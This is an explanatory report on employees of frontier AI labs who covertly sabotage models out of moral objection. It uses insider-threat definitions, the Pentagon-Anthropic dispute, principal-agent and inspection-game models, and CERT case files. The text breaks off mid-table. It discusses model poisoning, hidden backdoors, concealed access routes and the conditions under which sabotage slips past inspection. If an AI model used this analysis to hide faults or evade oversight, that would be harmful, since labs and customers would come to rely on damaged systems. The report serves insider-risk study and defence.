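# Sabotage by engineers who object to how their work is used, and what it means for frontier AI labs

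## What morally motivated sabotage is and how it differs from refusing, leaking and quitting

Morally motivated sabotage is deliberate, covert damage to an organisation's product by someone who works there and thinks the way the product is used is wrong. Damage includes delay and loss of quality as well as destruction. Security agencies class sabotage as a form of insider threat, the danger that someone with legitimate access will use that access to do harm. The insiders they usually describe are thieves, spies, careless staff and employees out for revenge.

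In March 2026 Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the US Department of War, said on the All-In podcast that a rogue AI developer could "poison the model" the military relied on (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*). Such a developer might make the model useless to the military, train it to produce falsehoods or have it ignore instructions. The department had just broken with Anthropic, which would not allow its Claude models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. In Ma's account, Michael was voicing a fear and pointed to no actual case.

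### Insiders, threats and sabotage

US government bodies differ on who counts as an insider. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, includes anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them, and its examples include people who develop the organisation's products. The National Insider Threat Task Force counts only people who have access now, according to *Insider Threat Mitigation*, an archived CISA page.

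Until 2023, Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) defined an insider as a person who exploits legitimate access for unauthorised purposes, or intends to. It then widened the definition to anyone with present or past access or knowledge, reasoning that well-meaning staff also cause harm. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, keep the older sense, in which an insider is someone who betrays trust, and object that NPSA's new wording makes "literally everyone" an insider.

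For an AI company, the wide definition of an insider is more useful. It covers anyone with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information, including contractors and recent leavers who can still log in. A definition that depends on betrayal would cover an engineer who objects to a contract only after they had acted, because until then they are an ordinary trusted colleague. Insider threat, or insider risk, is the chance that an insider uses their access to cause harm, deliberately or through carelessness. NPSA's definition of insider risk covers "action or inaction", which helps because an engineer can harm a project by noticing a fault and leaving it in place.

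Sabotage is harder to define when the product is software. *Categories of Insider Threats*, published by the Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US industry association, describes it as an insider's destruction of electronic or physical property. Someone who makes a model slightly worse hasn't destroyed any property. CISA's broader definition covers deliberate actions to harm physical or virtual infrastructure, including deleting code and ignoring maintenance procedures.

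Under US federal law (18 USC 2156), a person who wilfully makes national-defence material "in a defective manner", intending to obstruct the national defence, faces up to ten years in prison. In wartime or a declared national emergency, 18 USC 2154 also covers a person who merely has "reason to believe" that the act may obstruct the war effort. Both sections use factory terms (tool, machine, utensil), and a court would have to decide whether these cover an AI model. Both also concern what the maker intended or had reason to expect, so a pacifist and a paid foreign agent who each set out to obstruct national defence commit the same offence.

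### How a model is made and changed

Frontier labs train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such a model starts as a network with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers assemble a vast body of text and other data, and a training program adjusts the weights repeatedly until the network predicts that data well. The lab then trains the model further, both by supplying examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and by having people judge the model's answers and shifting the weights towards the kind they prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Martin and Mercer note that poorly paid gig workers, whose ethical values are largely unknown, do much of this work, so the insiders at this stage are not all well-known researchers. Engineers also write system instructions, which the model receives before a user's request, and add guardrails to catch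 harmful answers. To release the model, the lab puts the finished weights on servers that customers can reach, and it may later replace them with a new version. People can therefore alter a model through its data, its later training, its instructions, its guardrails or the released copy. Colleagues can read the instructions because they are plain text, but nobody can tell everything a model will do by reading its weights. This is why engineers worry about backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only under a chosen condition.

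### What an objecting engineer can do

Suppose a lab signs a contract with a surveillance agency. A manager asks an engineer to fine-tune the model on the agency's material so that it can sort intercepted messages and pick out people for analysts to look at. The engineer believes the agency will use the system against lawful protesters. Work of this general kind already goes on. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo mainly about AI systems as insiders, says that Department of War data was reportedly used to fine-tune a model.

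The engineer has at least eight options. They differ most in whether the employer knows about the objection and whether it can still get the work done.

| Response | What the engineer does | Does the employer know? | Can it still get the work done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Builds the system as asked and keeps the objection private | No | Yes |
| Argue internally | Tells managers that the lab should drop or narrow the contract, and keeps working | Yes | Yes |
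| Refuse openly | Declines the task and says so | Yes | Yes, once a colleague takes it over |
| Ask for reassignment | Requests a move to another team | It knows of the request, perhaps not the reason | Yes, after a handover |
| Resign | Leaves, with or without a public statement | It knows of the departure, perhaps not the reason | Yes, after finding a replacement |
| Disclose | Tells a regulator, a legislator or a journalist about the system | Often only later, and it may never learn who spoke | Yes, unless outsiders intervene |
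| Slow down quietly | Lets deadlines slip and blames the difficulty of the task | No | Late, and without knowing why |
| Damage covertly | Hands over a system made worse on purpose | No | No, though it believes so |

An engineer can hide an objection without harming anything. If an engineer who objects to a project asks for a transfer "to learn something new," the lab loses only that engineer's work on the project, and it knows about the loss.

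How easily a lab can replace engineers who refuse varies. Michael remarked on All-In that the leading AI companies compete over about a thousand researchers, who move between them. If many refused at once, the lab might find nobody to take over the task. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed an open letter backing Anthropic's limits and urging their own leaders to follow, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). About a week later Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior robotics engineer at OpenAI, resigned and gave her reasons in public, as Ma reported. Open dissent on that scale can do a company considerable harm, but its managers know about it and can bargain, hire or give up the contract.

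CISA lists unauthorised disclosure beside sabotage as a way insiders do damage, and leaking classified material to the press certainly counts. But disclosure also includes whistleblowing, which means telling someone who can act, inside or outside the organisation, about suspected wrongdoing, and parts of it may be lawful. Disclosure also has different effects from sabotage. After a newspaper describes a surveillance system, the system still works as it did before. The agency may lose secrecy, public support or eventually the contract, but it is not relying on a tool that someone has damaged, as it would be after sabotage.

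Quiet slowdown is closer to covert damage. The political scientists John Brehm and Scott Gates call it dissent-shirking, in which a worker withholds effort out of opposition to the policy that the work serves. From outside, it looks like ordinary difficulty. Covert damage differs mainly in that it leaves the lab with a system it wrongly trusts, rather than one that works but is visibly late.

An objector might choose covert sabotage because, if the lab can give the task to a colleague, refusing only avoids personal involvement and does nothing for the protesters. Spoiling the system may then seem the only way to stop it. This is a serious argument for a person who cares more about the outcome than about taking part, but the sabotage may not work as intended. The lab may find the fault in testing and repair it, in which case the engineer has only delayed the system, and has lost a job and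 may go to prison. If nobody finds the fault, the engineer has little control over who suffers, since a spoiled system may wrongly pick out innocent people as easily as it overlooks the protesters. And managers who never learn of an objection have no reason to reconsider the contract.

### The company and the lone employee

The same comparison separates an objecting employee from a company that limits what its customers may do. Anthropic stated its limits and argued over them with the department. Court-released emails between its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Michael show that the fight was over guardrails, not access, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*. A customer in that position knows what it cannot have and can go elsewhere. OpenAI and xAI agreed to contracts that allow all lawful uses, as Fortune reported. Going elsewhere took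 time, because until shortly before the break Claude had been the only AI model authorised for classified settings, and President Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. That dependence was a real problem for the department, but one it could see.

A company that publishes a limit on its model is refusing openly, as an engineer does by declining a task. It would be committing sabotage if it supplied the model as fit for a purpose and secretly made it fail at that purpose.

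On All-In, Michael grouped the fear of a rogue developer with fears that the company might shut the software off or that a guardrail might trigger a refusal during an operation. One of the hosts also moved quickly from a company's terms of use to an employee who "goes on some lunatic moral tirade". An outage or a refusal could be dangerous, but soldiers would notice it at once, whereas they might not notice tampering.

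On CNBC, Michael made a different argument, that Anthropic might "pollute" the supply chain, citing the values the company builds into Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Is the US military actually afraid of Claude?* that rival labs also build guardrails into their models, so the argument gives no reason to single out Anthropic. Michael's complaint is about the company's design choices, and it could hold even if every employee did nothing wrong.

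The department formally labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a term from procurement law that two statutes define differently. One statute defines it as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system, a definition restated in the procurement clause *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022). Secret tampering is clearly the kind of conduct this covers, although "adversary" is an odd word for an employee acting on conscience. A limit that the supplier announces in advance fits the definition less well.

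### Where motive matters

Standard guidance attributes deliberate insider threats to personal motives. CISA describes intentional threats as acts "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance", and its typical example is an employee who wants to "get even" over a missed promotion or bonus. MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource* quotes a January 2026 statement in which the agency again wrote of "personal gain or revenge". CISA's definitions do include political and social causes, but under terrorism, which it treats as a kind of violence. The agency revised its longer guide in September 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* lists additions including remote work, the use of AI to deceive, and employees who leave on bad terms. An engineer whose only objection to the job is one customer does not clearly fit any of these categories.

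This makes sabotage hard to predict. The engineer in the surveillance example may have a good salary, a recent promotion and an admirable manager, and could truthfully report no grievance about pay or status. Such a person may also have decided in advance to accept dismissal or prison, so the threat of punishment would deter them less than it would a thief. A programme that looks for debt and resentment could miss this engineer. Opposition to the contract doesn't single the engineer out either, because hundreds of harmless colleagues share it, and those who sign open letters have already chosen to object publicly. An employee can also hold a sincere principle and resent a personal slight at the same time.

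Motive matters much less once someone has done the damage. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the usual US definitions cover harm even when the insider believes the act is righteous. If an engineer makes the surveillance system miss half the messages it should flag, the effect is the same whether they wanted to shield protesters or took a bribe. The size of the harm depends on the person's access and skill, and on how long the fault goes unnoticed.

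Motive can still have some effect on how dangerous a saboteur is. Martin and Mercer judge that the most dangerous insiders are those recruited and directed by a capable outside group, such as a hostile intelligence service. A lone objector has no such backing. Unlike a vengeful employee, an objector also has a reason to limit the damage to the use that seems wrong. But good intentions may not be enough to limit it if the lab serves the same weights to a hospital and to the surveillance agency.

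## Formal models of workers who oppose what their work is used for

Economists and political scientists usually analyse disobedient staff with principal-agent models. A principal, such as an employer or a legislature, gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may have different goals. In the simplest versions, the agent wants only pay and leisure. An engineer who objects to a surveillance contract also cares what the work does to other people, so the useful models here are those that include this motive.

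### Working, shirking and sabotage

*Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (Brehm and Gates, 1997) examines why public employees in the United States work as hard as they do, and distinguishes three ways they might not. Leisure-shirking is withholding effort because they would rather not work. Dissent-shirking, the quiet slowdown described earlier, is withholding effort because they oppose the policy. Sabotage is "the production of negative output", as quoted from the book in *Exit, Voice, and Sabotage* (Schuster, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2021).

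"Negative" here means that a saboteur takes away some of the useful work colleagues have added to the surveillance system, whereas a diligent engineer might add ten units and an idle one none. A manager who looks only at the week's output can't tell whether an engineer is bored or objects to the surveillance contract. A bonus might motivate a bored engineer, but it wouldn't change the contract a dissenting one objects to. A saboteur may even look busy, because it takes effort and skill to make a fault that passes for an honest mistake.

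Schuster and colleagues point out that shirking and sabotage are hard to tell apart in practice, since officials can make a policy fail by not carrying it out. They count dissent-shirking as a kind of sabotage, and report that their findings on sabotage hold when dissent-shirking is excluded.

Most principal-agent research focuses on how supervisors monitor and punish subordinates. In *When Supervision Fails to Induce Compliance*, Brehm and Gates (1994) built a model that gives equal attention to subordinates' motives and abilities. They concluded that compliance depends more on what subordinates were already inclined to do than on how often or how severely supervisors punish them. Their later book adds the influence of fellow employees and members of the public. It also distinguishes "functional" preferences, such as commitment to the job and its public importance, from "solidary" ones,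 which concern what colleagues expect.

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, Brehm and Gates studied federal employees, social workers and the police, combining computer simulations with statistics from surveys, observational studies and administrative records. Across these settings, they found that supervisors' power to coerce had little to do with how hard people worked. Colleagues, clients and the nature of the job mattered more.

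This is less reassuring than it sounds for an employer with an unpopular contract. Brehm and Gates argue that subordinates' own preferences are the real limit on a supervisor's power to coerce, and these preferences overwhelmingly matched what the public wanted from the agencies. The agencies could function with weak supervisors because most of the staff already wanted to do the work. A lab that asks engineers to build something they think is wrong has the same weak supervision without the willing staff.

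Later evidence suggests that supervision has more effect. In 2013 the New York Police Department began requiring officers to justify every stop of a suspect to their superiors, fully and in writing. A study of millions of police records found that officers were highly responsive to this scrutiny, according to Princeton University's *Police Officers Highly Motivated by Supervisor Scrutiny* (2017). *Monitoring, Motivation and Management*, a field experiment in telephone call centres, tested whether employees are "rational cheaters", who shirk whenever they expect to gain more than they lose. The researchers varied the amount of monitoring without telling the staff. A significant fraction of employees behaved roughly like rational cheaters, but many others did not respond to the changes. How employees responded was related to how well they felt the company treated them.

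Both studies concern conduct that leaves a record a supervisor can check. They are therefore a better guide to whether a lab can stop engineers from skipping a required review than to whether it can stop a skilled engineer from hiding a fault.

### Why employers hire people who care

An employer worried about objectors might try to hire only people who don't mind what their work is used for. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) explains why a legislature that wants expert officials may be unable to do this. The paper calls an official who cares about policy a "zealot" and one who cares only about material rewards a "slacker", regardless of how hard either works at the start.

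Their model has two periods. The legislature first sets an official's discretion, which is the range of policies the official may choose from. The official, who alone knows whether they are a zealot or a slacker, then decides whether to do the work needed to become an expert. Chance events affect how any policy turns out, and only an expert can see them before choosing. After choosing a policy, the official decides whether to stay for the second period or take an outside job. An official who wants to stay keeps the post with a fixed probability, which represents job security. The legislature can reward expertise with more discretion.

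In the model, the outcome is the policy plus the chance event. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the legislature wants an outcome of 0 and the event is +3. An untrained slacker, who has no opinions about policy, chooses 0 as the best guess, and the outcome is 3. An expert slacker would choose −3, and the outcome would be 0. An expert zealot who wants an outcome of 1 chooses −2, and the outcome is 1.

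The legislature would most like to employ an expert slacker, but none exists in equilibrium, when everyone is responding as well as they can to everyone else. The reward for becoming an expert is the freedom to bend policy, which a slacker doesn't value. The legislature must therefore choose between 3 and 1, and it does better to accept the zealot's 1. Gailmard and Patty find two kinds of equilibrium. In a "regime of clerkship", nobody becomes an expert or stays long. In "politicized competence", only zealots do, and the legislature has knowingly created the problem of controlling them.

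Job security matters because much of an official's expertise, such as knowledge of an agency's records and procedures, is worth little elsewhere. An official who might lose the post next year has less reason to acquire it. Leading AI researchers, by contrast, move between companies, so the labour market already rewards much of what they know, and a lab can hire skilled people who are indifferent to its mission. Gailmard and Patty say that their argument doesn't cover such general skills, though it still holds if even part of a skill's value is tied to the present job. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) extended this line of work to wages and promotion. They found that the personnel rules that sort slackers from zealots depend heavily on whether the expertise has value in the private sector.

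The argument still partly applies to some labs. People who join because of a company's stated purpose may regard influence over how it uses its models as part of their compensation. Gailmard and Patty mention a similar model of the press, in which journalists accept lower wages for the chance to slant stories later. If a lab then takes on a customer such employees oppose, it in effect cuts the compensation of the people it most wanted to hire.

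Zealots in this model bend policy only within limits the legislature has chosen, so they aren't saboteurs. Gailmard's *Expertise, Subversion, and Bureaucratic Discretion* comes closer to sabotage by letting an official step outside those limits at some personal loss. The question of detection remains.

### The inspection game

Game theorists use the inspection game to model situations in which one side may break a rule unnoticed and the other can spend resources to check. Here the players are a lab and an engineer who objects to a contract. The rest of this section uses illustrative numbers in arbitrary units, not estimates for any real company.

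The engineer decides whether to sabotage the work, and the lab decides whether to inspect it without knowing what the engineer has done. Honest work is worth 0 to the engineer. Undetected sabotage is worth g, which for a moral objector is the value of having stopped a wrong. If the lab inspects sabotaged work, it finds and repairs the fault, and the engineer loses F, which represents the loss of the job, a reputation, and perhaps liberty. Inspecting lowers the lab's payoff by k but prevents a loss of L from sabotage, where L is larger than k.

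| | Lab inspects | Lab does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer sabotages | Engineer −F, lab −k | Engineer +g, lab −L |
| Engineer works honestly | Engineer 0, lab −k | Engineer 0, lab 0 |

If the lab always inspected, nobody would sabotage, so the lab would have no reason to keep inspecting. Once it stopped, workers would gain from sabotage, and the lab would gain from inspecting again. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random, each with a probability that makes the other's two options equally good.

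If the lab inspects with probability p, the engineer's expected payoff from sabotage is (1 − p)g − pF. The engineer is indifferent between sabotage and honest work when this equals 0, which gives p = g/(g + F). If the engineer sabotages with probability s, the lab loses k by inspecting and an average of sL by not inspecting. The lab is indifferent when these losses are equal, which gives s = k/L.

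With g = 6, F = 10, k = 1 and L = 50, the lab inspects 6/16 of the time, or 37.5%, and the engineer sabotages 1/50 of the time, or 2%. If the engineer then learns something worse about the contract and g rises to 10, the inspection rate rises to 10/20, or 50%, but the sabotage rate stays at 2%.

In this model, a stronger motive for sabotage makes the lab inspect more often but leaves the sabotage rate at 2%, because the engineer's motive appears only in the formula for inspection. If engineers began to sabotage more than 2% of the time, each inspection would be worth more than the lab spends on it, so the lab would inspect everything and engineers would no longer gain from sabotage. Because the lab inspects more, sabotage that escapes inspection falls from 1.25% of cases to 1%.

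Harsher punishment leads the lab to inspect less but doesn't change the sabotage rate. If F rises from 10 to 30, the lab needs to inspect only about 17% of the time to keep the engineer indifferent. Sabotage remains at 2%, and more of it gets through. In this game, the lab can lower the sabotage rate by making inspection cheaper. Halving k halves the rate to 1%.

Now suppose that only some engineers object, and the lab can't tell which. If a tenth of them object, the overall sabotage rate is still 2%, so one objector in five commits sabotage. But if only one engineer in a hundred objects, the average loss per engineer from inspecting nobody is 0.5, which is less than the cost of an inspection. The lab then inspects nobody, and every objector commits sabotage. The lab can therefore leave a danger unchecked because it is rare, unless the possible loss is large enough to justify inspection.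 If L were 500 instead of 50, inspection would be worthwhile even if only one engineer in a hundred objected.

These results also assume that the lab keeps adjusting its checks to the sabotage it expects. It could instead announce a fixed inspection rate and keep to it. At a rate of 40%, an engineer with g = 6 would expect to lose by committing sabotage, and the lab would spend 0.4 per engineer, compared with an average cost of 1 in the original equilibrium. The policy would be hard to maintain after years in which inspectors find nothing. Motive also matters again under a fixed rate. If g rises to 10 while inspection stays at 40%, sabotage has an expected payoff of 2, so the objector goes ahead.

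### Adding the option of leaving

In the basic game the engineer can only sabotage or comply. The economist Albert Hirschman, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), wrote that members disappointed by an organisation can also leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. People who are loyal, in the sense of being attached to the organisation, tend to stay and argue for longer. Schuster and colleagues use "loyalty" more narrowly, to mean carrying out a policy faithfully despite one's concerns, and they add sabotage as a fourth response.

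Suppose the lab has fixed its inspection rate at 20%, with g = 6 and F = 10 as before. Sabotage is worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 to the engineer. Quitting is worth 1, which is 4 for the relief of no longer taking part minus 3 for lost income, unvested shares and disruption. Complying is still worth 0, so the engineer sabotages.

If the cost of quitting falls to 1, quitting is worth 3 and the engineer leaves. At the old cost of quitting, the lab could get the same result by inspecting enough to push the value of sabotage below 1. Sabotage is worth 6 − 16p, where p is the inspection rate, so the rate would have to exceed 5/16, or 31.25%.

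| Inspection rate | Cost of quitting | Value of sabotage | Value of quitting | What the objector does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3 | 2.8 | 1 | Sabotages |
| 20% | 1 | 2.8 | 3 | Quits |
| 31.25% | 3 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 35% | 3 | 0.4 | 1 | Quits |

Which remedy is cheaper depends on how many people object. If each inspection costs 1, raising the inspection rate from 20% to just over 31.25% costs the lab about 0.11 per engineer employed. Offering to reduce the cost of quitting by 2 costs the lab at most 2 per engineer who accepts. Leaving aside the cost of replacing those who quit, the offer is cheaper if fewer than about one engineer in eighteen accepts it. It could become expensive if people who were going to leave anyway claimed to be objectors.

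Easier exit prevents sabotage in this example because the engineer gets a lot of relief from not taking part. An engineer who cares mainly about the protesters the system will identify gets less relief, since a replacement will finish the job. If relief is worth 2 instead of 4, even the easier exit is worth only 1, and the engineer still sabotages. Easy exit is therefore a good safeguard against sabotage by people who want no part in the project, but a poor one when they want to stop it.

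Voice might help them more. Suppose the engineer gains 8 if the lab drops the contract, but loses 1 in strained relations with managers by arguing for this. If the argument fails, the engineer quits, because a known objector can expect close inspection. If quitting means a loss of 3, speaking up beats sabotage only when it has more than a 40% chance of success. If quitting means a loss of 1, a 20% chance is enough to make speaking up the best choice, because the engineer loses less when the argument fails.

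Hirschman worried about a different effect of easy exit: the people who care most may leave first instead of staying to complain. A 2017 survey of more than 1,700 Brazilian federal public servants gives some support to this worry. Schuster and colleagues conducted it under President Michel Temer, whose government many regarded as lacking democratic legitimacy and integrity. They measured public service motivation, which combines self-sacrifice, compassion, commitment to public values and attraction to public service. Staff with more of it were more likely to speak up against policies they thought contrary to the public interest, to sabotage those policies and to want to leave. Schuster and colleagues conclude that such staff restrain a bad government in the short run, but that their later departure leaves it less restrained.

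The survey can't show how often people sabotaged their work, and Temer's government was an unusual case. But the results suggest that an employer who hires people for their conscience can't expect all of their dissent to be open.

### What happens when the assumptions change

*What Motivates Bureaucrats* (Golden 2000), a study of government officials in the Reagan years, opens with a remark by the organisation theorist James March: "We know more about abstract agents dealing with abstract principals" than about real bureaucrats and politicians. The same criticism applies to the inspection game. Several of its assumptions fit a moral objector at an AI lab badly, and changing some of them affects the results more than changing others.

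The penalty F means little to an objector already resigned to dismissal or prison. If F is 0, sabotage is worth 4.8 at a 20% inspection rate, and cutting the cost of quitting to 1 no longer persuades the engineer to leave unless the lab also inspects more than half the time. No inspection rate deters an objector who would welcome a trial as a chance to expose the contract, because that person gains something even from getting caught. Inspection then works only as quality control, but it is still worth having because it finds the fault before the customer relies on it.

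The game also assumes that an inspection always finds the fault. This is doubtful for AI models, because inspectors can learn little from their weights. If an inspection finds the fault only half the time, the lab must inspect 75% of the work to keep the engineer with g = 6 indifferent, and the equilibrium sabotage rate doubles to 4%. If it finds the fault less than 37.5% of the time, even inspecting everything wouldn't deter the engineer. Better tests may then be worth more to a lab than more frequent inspections.

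Other omissions make the game too pessimistic. Sabotage usually means lying to colleagues, which most people dislike. If deceiving the team subtracts 2 from the engineer's payoff whether or not the lab finds out, sabotage at a 20% inspection rate is worth only 0.8. The engineer then prefers to quit even when quitting subtracts 3. In a national survey reported in Minkler's *Shirking and Motivations in Firms* (2002), 82.7% of respondents said they would very likely keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. Moral reasons ranked highest among their motives, ahead of enjoyment of the work, peer pressure and positive incentives.

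People may describe themselves too favorably in such surveys, and the agreement in question was only to work hard. Moral motives make sabotage unattractive to most employees, but they also drive the few who consider it. An objector may feel that the employer broke the agreement first, for example by using a medical model for surveillance, or may think that lying to six colleagues is a small wrong compared with the one they hope to prevent.

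So far g has stood for what the engineer thinks sabotage would achieve, but the engineer may have misunderstood the contract. Suppose an engineer values stopping a real abuse at 10 and spoiling a legitimate system at −10. If they are 80% sure of the abuse, they expect a gain of 8 − 2 = 6, the figure used above. At 60% the expected gain is only 2, and sabotage has a negative value at a 20% inspection rate, so fairly modest doubts are enough to change the decision.

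A lab that can truthfully explain how a customer uses its model may therefore prevent some sabotage without inspecting anyone. Secrecy makes this hard, since an engineer without access to classified work has to rely on rumour or managers' assurances. If the engineer's suspicions are correct, a full explanation will strengthen the motive for sabotage. Schuster and colleagues add that officials who regard a policy as unprincipled may only disagree with its values, and that by sabotaging it they may override a legitimate democratic choice.

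The game also treats g as fixed. Carnegie Mellon's MERIT simulation, by contrast, follows how an employee's grievance grows over time.

### Groups, and failures that nobody can explain

The engineer in the game acts alone, but objections to a contract often spread through a team. Secret cooperation is risky because any accomplice might report it, whereas open protest gets stronger with each person who joins. If an engineer needs four accomplices, and each has a 5% chance of telling a manager, the chance that nobody talks is about 81%. Combined with a 20% inspection rate, this risk cuts the value of sabotage from 2.8 to about 0.4, and quitting becomes the better choice. But if one of the accomplices is the person who inspects the work, inspection offers no protection, however often it takes place.

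*Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency* (Heo and Wirsching, 2025) models covert resistance by a group whose motive is explicit. A politician who knows whether a reform is good decides whether to introduce it. Public employees dislike the reform, but only they know how much. They can secretly make services worse, though doing so leaves them somewhat worse off. Voters see only how good the services are when they decide whether to re-elect the politician. Heo and Wirsching have in mind cases such as New York in 2021, where sanitation workers left rubbish uncollected for more than a week in parts of the city around the start of a vaccine mandate for municipal staff.

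In the model, employees resist if they dislike the reform enough. Resistance is most attractive when voters are undecided, because voters who strongly favour the reform will support it despite poor services, and voters who expect it to fail will oppose it anyway. The possibility of resistance also makes the quality of services a worse guide to how good the reform is, so voters rely more on what they already believed. Those inclined to support the reform become more forgiving of a failure, since sabotage might explain it, while the added uncertainty makes those inclined against the reform less willing to credit it for a success.

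A government agency can have a similar problem when an AI model it uses performs badly. The task may have been too hard, the lab may have made an honest mistake, or someone may have tampered with the model. An agency that trusts the lab may blame a rogue employee, while one that distrusts it may give the lab little credit even for good results. The comparison is loose, because an agency can test a model in ways that voters can't test a reform.

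Heo and Wirsching also find that the power to resist can hurt the employees who have it. When a reform is popular, a politician can introduce a bad version and blame its failure on the employees. They would then be better off if they could promise in advance not to interfere. But such a promise isn't believable, because they still gain by resisting the reform once it is in place.

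## What security researchers learned from insider case files

The inspection game predicts what an engineer will do from what the engineer wants. Security researchers instead collected cases in which an employee had already damaged an employer's computers, and traced each one back to its beginnings. Most of the people in their files had a grudge. Only some of the findings depend on the grudge, and those may not apply to an engineer who likes the job but objects to one customer.

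### The Secret Service study

The US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, jointly studied attacks by insiders on banks, telecommunications firms, government bodies and other critical infrastructure. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) covers 49 cases from 1996 to 2002 in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organisation or harm a particular person. The researchers found the cases in news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's own computer-fraud investigations. They left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, but their criteria did not exclude people who acted on principle.

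The researchers worked backwards from the first damage to when the insider seems to have had the idea. They read court records and investigators' files, and answered several hundred questions about each case. They also interviewed representatives of 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies, but only one of the insiders. The study's findings about motive therefore come largely from victims, investigators and court papers.

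| Feature of the insider | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Worked in a technical job, such as system administrator or programmer | 86% |
| Had a grievance beforehand | 85% |
| Acted after a particular event or series of events | 92% |
| Wanted revenge, at least in part | 84% |
| Had already drawn attention for worrying behaviour | 80% |
| Had told others of resentment or a wish to do harm | 58% |
| Had left the organisation by the time of the attack | 59% |

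The most common trigger was losing the job (47%), followed by a dispute with the employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Of the insiders with a grievance, 92% had a grievance about work. The worrying behaviour was mostly ordinary: lateness, absence, arguments with colleagues and poor performance. Each percentage excludes cases where the files lacked the relevant information.

Some insiders were open about their intentions. One technician emailed his employer that if he had to take on a task he disliked, he would do it with "very little effort and no attention to detail". He later resigned, and the owner let him keep an email account as a paying customer. Several weeks later, after telling a relative and a former colleague that he meant to do harm, he deleted the company's billing system.

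Not every saboteur was angry. One well-respected employee, proud of his reputation in the company, damaged his own project to hide that he was missing his deadlines. His case is useful because nothing about his standing would have prompted anyone to check on him.

### How a grievance grows in the MERIT model

These percentages show how often each feature appeared, but not how one led to another, so CERT built a model called MERIT (Management and Education of the Risk of Insider Threat) to show that. *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008) describes the model as a set of feedback loops based on 30 sabotage cases with enough detail about the order of events. In some loops a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns on the cooling in a warm room, while in others the change reinforces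 itself.

*Comparing Insider IT Sabotage and Espionage* (Band, Cappelli and colleagues, 2006) describes a real case that includes nearly every stage. A man had created a manufacturer's original computer network and had a long personal relationship with its owner. After he had conflicts with colleagues, including a physical one, the company demoted and transferred him, and he then worked for someone he used to supervise. When the company expanded into other states and countries, it gave the new networking work to people with more technical skill.

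MERIT begins with an unmet expectation, which Moore and colleagues define as an unsatisfied assumption that the organisation will, or won't, do something. All 30 saboteurs had an unmet expectation. Some had expected a bonus or promotion, and others had expected to be free to use company computers as they liked. Managers can help create such expectations. Band and colleagues note that some insiders who had long been exempt from rules became resentful when managers suddenly enforced them.

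Resentment then shows in quarrels, absences and broken rules, and a manager has to decide whether to punish them. A reprimand may work because the employee sees that someone is paying attention and stops. If the employee is prone to react badly, it adds stress and a new grievance, which lead to more misconduct and heavier punishment. The reprimand may also teach the employee to hide the misconduct.

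In one case that escalated quickly, a project manager warned a 20-year-old webmaster at a government facility that any more trouble would mean dismissal. The webmaster then came in late seven times, and managers confined him to a single server and restricted his remote access. After another quarrel, his supervisor drafted a dismissal letter but didn't tell him. The webmaster broke into the supervisor's computer, found the letter and planted a destructive program on the network.

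Doing nothing is risky too, since an employee who gets away with small violations may try larger ones. Moore and colleagues admit that they learned much more from the cases about what employers should not do than about what they should do.

Next the insider prepares. MERIT distinguishes the ways into a computer system that managers know about from those they don't. The number of unknown ones grows when an insider secretly creates an account or managers forget an old one. Three-quarters of the 30 saboteurs had created a way in that their employer didn't know about. Dismissal therefore doesn't always keep an insider out, because the employer can close only the routes it knows about. In the wider set of 49 cases, 57% of the insiders had no authorised access when they attacked.

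The manufacturer's administrator openly moved the programs that ran the factory onto one server, over his supervisor's objections. He wrote a program to delete them, tested it after hours and set it to run three weeks later. Just before the company dismissed him, he intimidated a human resources employee into letting him take home the only backup tapes. The company never recovered the software, lost more than $10 million and laid off 80 people.

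His supervisor had already tried to dismiss him, but the owners had refused. Management also declined to monitor his network activity, which Band and colleagues attribute to his long service and ties to senior people. They call the general pattern the "trust trap". An organisation that trusts its staff audits them less. It then discovers fewer violations, concludes that the risk is low and trusts them more.

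Suppose a lab's staff break important security rules 20 times a year. The lab audits half of its systems and finds about 10 violations. To save money, it cuts the audits to a quarter of its systems and finds about five. If managers take this for better behaviour and halve the audits again, they will find two or three, while the staff still break the rules 20 times a year. Each cut in auditing reduces the number of violations found, which then seems to justify another cut.

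MERIT predicts only the direction of an effect. According to Band and colleagues, a model of this type can address whether a bank would lose less to insiders with background checks than without them. It can't predict who will attack or when.

### Saboteurs and spies compared

Employers usually guard against spies and saboteurs separately. To see whether they should, CERT worked with the Defense Personnel Security Research Center, a US defence body that studies why people with security clearances betray trust. The team compared nine espionage cases involving computers, contributed by the centre, with 30 sabotage cases from the two organisations' files. It modelled each crime separately and then built a third model from what the two crimes had in common.

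| Shared finding | Sabotage | Espionage |
|---|---|---|
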